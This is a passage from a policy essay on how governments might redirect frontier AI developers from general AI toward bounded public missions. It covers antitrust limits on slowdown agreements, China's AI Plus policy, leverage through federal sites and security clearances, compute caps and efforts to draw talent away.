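The accord is weak evidence that developers would refuse to change direction, because nobody asked them to. The government is urging them on. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a White House website, says that the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win, and lists the Genesis Mission among its efforts. A developer that wanted to follow the government's lead would conclude that it should go faster.

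### Calls for a slowdown, and a lawsuit

Some executives did ask for restraint in 2026. Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), examines the prospectus that Amodei's company issued before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own, but would adopt the other measures in "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did.

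Mowshowitz also describes Anthropic's central business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. He reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals without this. In terms of the developer's choice, Anthropic is telling them that L is very large. Companies tend to write the risk sections of a prospectus gloomily because they have to warn of anything that might hurt the business, but this warning is consistent with how Anthropic spends its money.

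OpenAI also faced conflicting pressures. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

An agreement between companies to slow down may also be illegal. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and a pact to release fewer or weaker products could break this rule. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work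 did not need to wait for one.

The claim may fail, because executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. But the suit makes private coordination riskier, and an assurance game requires coordination. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

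A mission could offer a lawful way round this. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries. It might approve a similar agreement in which each developer assigned a stated number of chips and engineers to public goals. Each company would then know what its rivals had promised, and officials could check that they kept those promises. However, the government would have to want the companies to hold back, which it currently does not.

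### China's "AI Plus" policy

China's government has more power over its companies than the American government does, and it has put more emphasis on using AI than on reaching AGI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI throughout science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It set targets for the use of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The policy's name and approach come from "Internet Plus", a 2015 plan to spread the internet through the economy.

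Chinese companies have embraced the policy without giving up open-ended generality. DeepSeek, whose open models made it famous in early 2025, describes AGI as its purpose. A month after the State Council published AI Plus, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a beginning and the goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

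The two aims are easy to combine because a general model is convenient for putting AI into a factory, a school and a tax office at once. A target for the share of people who use AI agents rewards whoever has the best general agent. The policy shows only that a powerful state can promote practical uses on a very large scale while its companies go on pursuing AGI. It is not a failed attempt at redirection, because better foundation models are also one of its goals. Jung's proposal for Britain, which also concentrates on how people use AI, could easily have the same result.

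### Data, sites and clearances

Governments control some things that developers cannot easily buy, such as scientific data from national laboratories. A laboratory could release accelerator data only to companies that promised to build a specialised system for running accelerators. That would probably attract start-ups in the field. But a frontier developer earns most of its money from work such as programming, for which accelerator data are of little use, so the data would have to be unusually valuable to change its plans.

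Electricity and land give a government much more to bargain with, because developers are short of both. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge, for AI data centres and new power plants. An executive order the same month sped up federal permits for data centres. If a data centre would earn $10 billion a year, opening it six months sooner is worth $5 billion in revenue, about eight times the Genesis awards, and costs the government very little.

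The government could reserve 10% of each such site for public goals. The effect would depend on what the developer would have done without the site. If it would have built the same data centre elsewhere, the condition would move a tenth of the computing from general systems to bounded ones. If it could not have built without the federal site, general systems would gain 90% of a new data centre, so the deal would still speed up their development, though by less than it would without the condition.

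Security clearance is another form of leverage. Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and a developer without clearance cannot compete for that work. The supply-chain designation had a wider effect because it also reached the Pentagon's contractors. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from the Pentagon itself might be at risk, but that the total loss could reach several billion. The Standard reports that the designation led one partner to drop Claude from a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which removed more than $100 million of expected revenue. Over 100 business customers also wrote to ask what the designation meant for them.

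The threat therefore put at risk several times the value of the government's purchases, and Anthropic still did not give in. It may have gained customers by refusing. Quartz reports that downloads of Claude rose 51% over the weekend when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The number of clients spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled after February, though a better product could also explain this.

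Threats of this kind can also affect research. After a government order against Anthropic in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such interventions had a "chilling effect" and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. This is one analyst's guess, and a company can delay a release without changing what it develops. An official who can punish a company at will can also use that power for other ends, such as pressing Anthropic to lift its limits on military use.

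### Missions joined to limits

The developer's choice shows why several supporters of redirection want to combine missions with other measures. In the example, a payment of $20 million fell $35 million short. The government could pay the extra $35 million for every team it wanted to move. It could instead put a $35 million tax or liability on the general work, which would change the comparison by the same amount without using public money.

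A limit on computation, such as the cap Aguirre proposes, lowers L. If no company may train a model above a certain size, a rival that stays in general work cannot get far ahead. If the cap reduced the value of a lead from $40 million to $4 million, the original payment of $20 million would be just enough. Companies also don't need to trust each other under a cap, since each can rely on the law to hold back the others.

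Evidence from car makers points the same way. Higher fuel prices reduced their patents for petrol engines, while public research money had no clear effect on them. A mission probably still adds something once a limit is in place, because engineers who can no longer train larger general models have to work on something else. They might work on reactors or diagnosis if a mission funds it, and otherwise on more persuasive advertising. A mission could therefore direct some of the effort that leaves general AI, though the limit would determine how much leaves.

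The combination has weaknesses. Under a cap, developers could still use better algorithms to make models of the permitted size more general. A tax needs a definition of general work, and a company could relabel its projects to avoid it. If only one country adopts the limits, L falls among its own companies but stays high against foreign ones. A government that believes it is in a race will not adopt the limits.

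### Talent, start-ups and universities

Supporters of missions can reply that frontier developers do not need to follow. A mission could focus on the people and institutions around them, where public money achieves more.

Universities are the clearest case. The federal government pays for more than half of American university research, while the Genesis awards equal less than 0.1% of the cloud companies' investment. A professor who needs a grant has good reason to work on a problem the Department of Energy wants solved. Suppose a mission funds 500 doctoral students to work on reactors and materials, and 200 of them would otherwise have studied general models. Ahmed and colleagues found that 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020. If the same share of those 200 would have done so, companies lose 140 possible recruits. Developers could hire replacements for some of them from abroad or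 from other industries, but perhaps not for the best of them.

A government cannot outbid AI companies for established researchers. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old about $250 million over four years, more than four times the whole Prometheus award. But some researchers change jobs for reasons other than pay. The same year Liam Fedus, a senior researcher at OpenAI, left to help found Periodic Labs, whose goal is to discover materials with AI and automated laboratories. More than 20 researchers from Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere joined him, some of them giving up large sums.

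That is the best example so far of skilled people leaving general AI for science, and private investors funded it with an initial $300 million. IFP names Periodic Labs, Lila Sciences and Radical AI among the start-ups that have raised substantial capital for automated laboratories, and advises the Department of Energy to let industry lead where it is already ahead. Public programmes could help such companies later, when many fail between a promising result and a product that sells. The Department of Energy's SCALEUP programme gives energy start-ups grants at that stage without taking a share of the company. The department can also write flexible contracts that pay a firm as it reaches milestones.

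Some of these start-ups have aims almost as broad as a frontier developer's. A company trying to build an artificial scientist for every branch of chemistry has narrowed its field, but it may still want the most general model it can get. A larger company could also buy the start-up and put its staff back to work on general systems.

Time is the greater difficulty. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2027 will enter the job market in 2032, and drawing talent away from frontier developers slows them only as long as they need people more than they need chips. Anthropic is trying to end that dependence with its plan to close the loop. If it succeeds, work on general systems would continue even if a mission hired away a hundred engineers.
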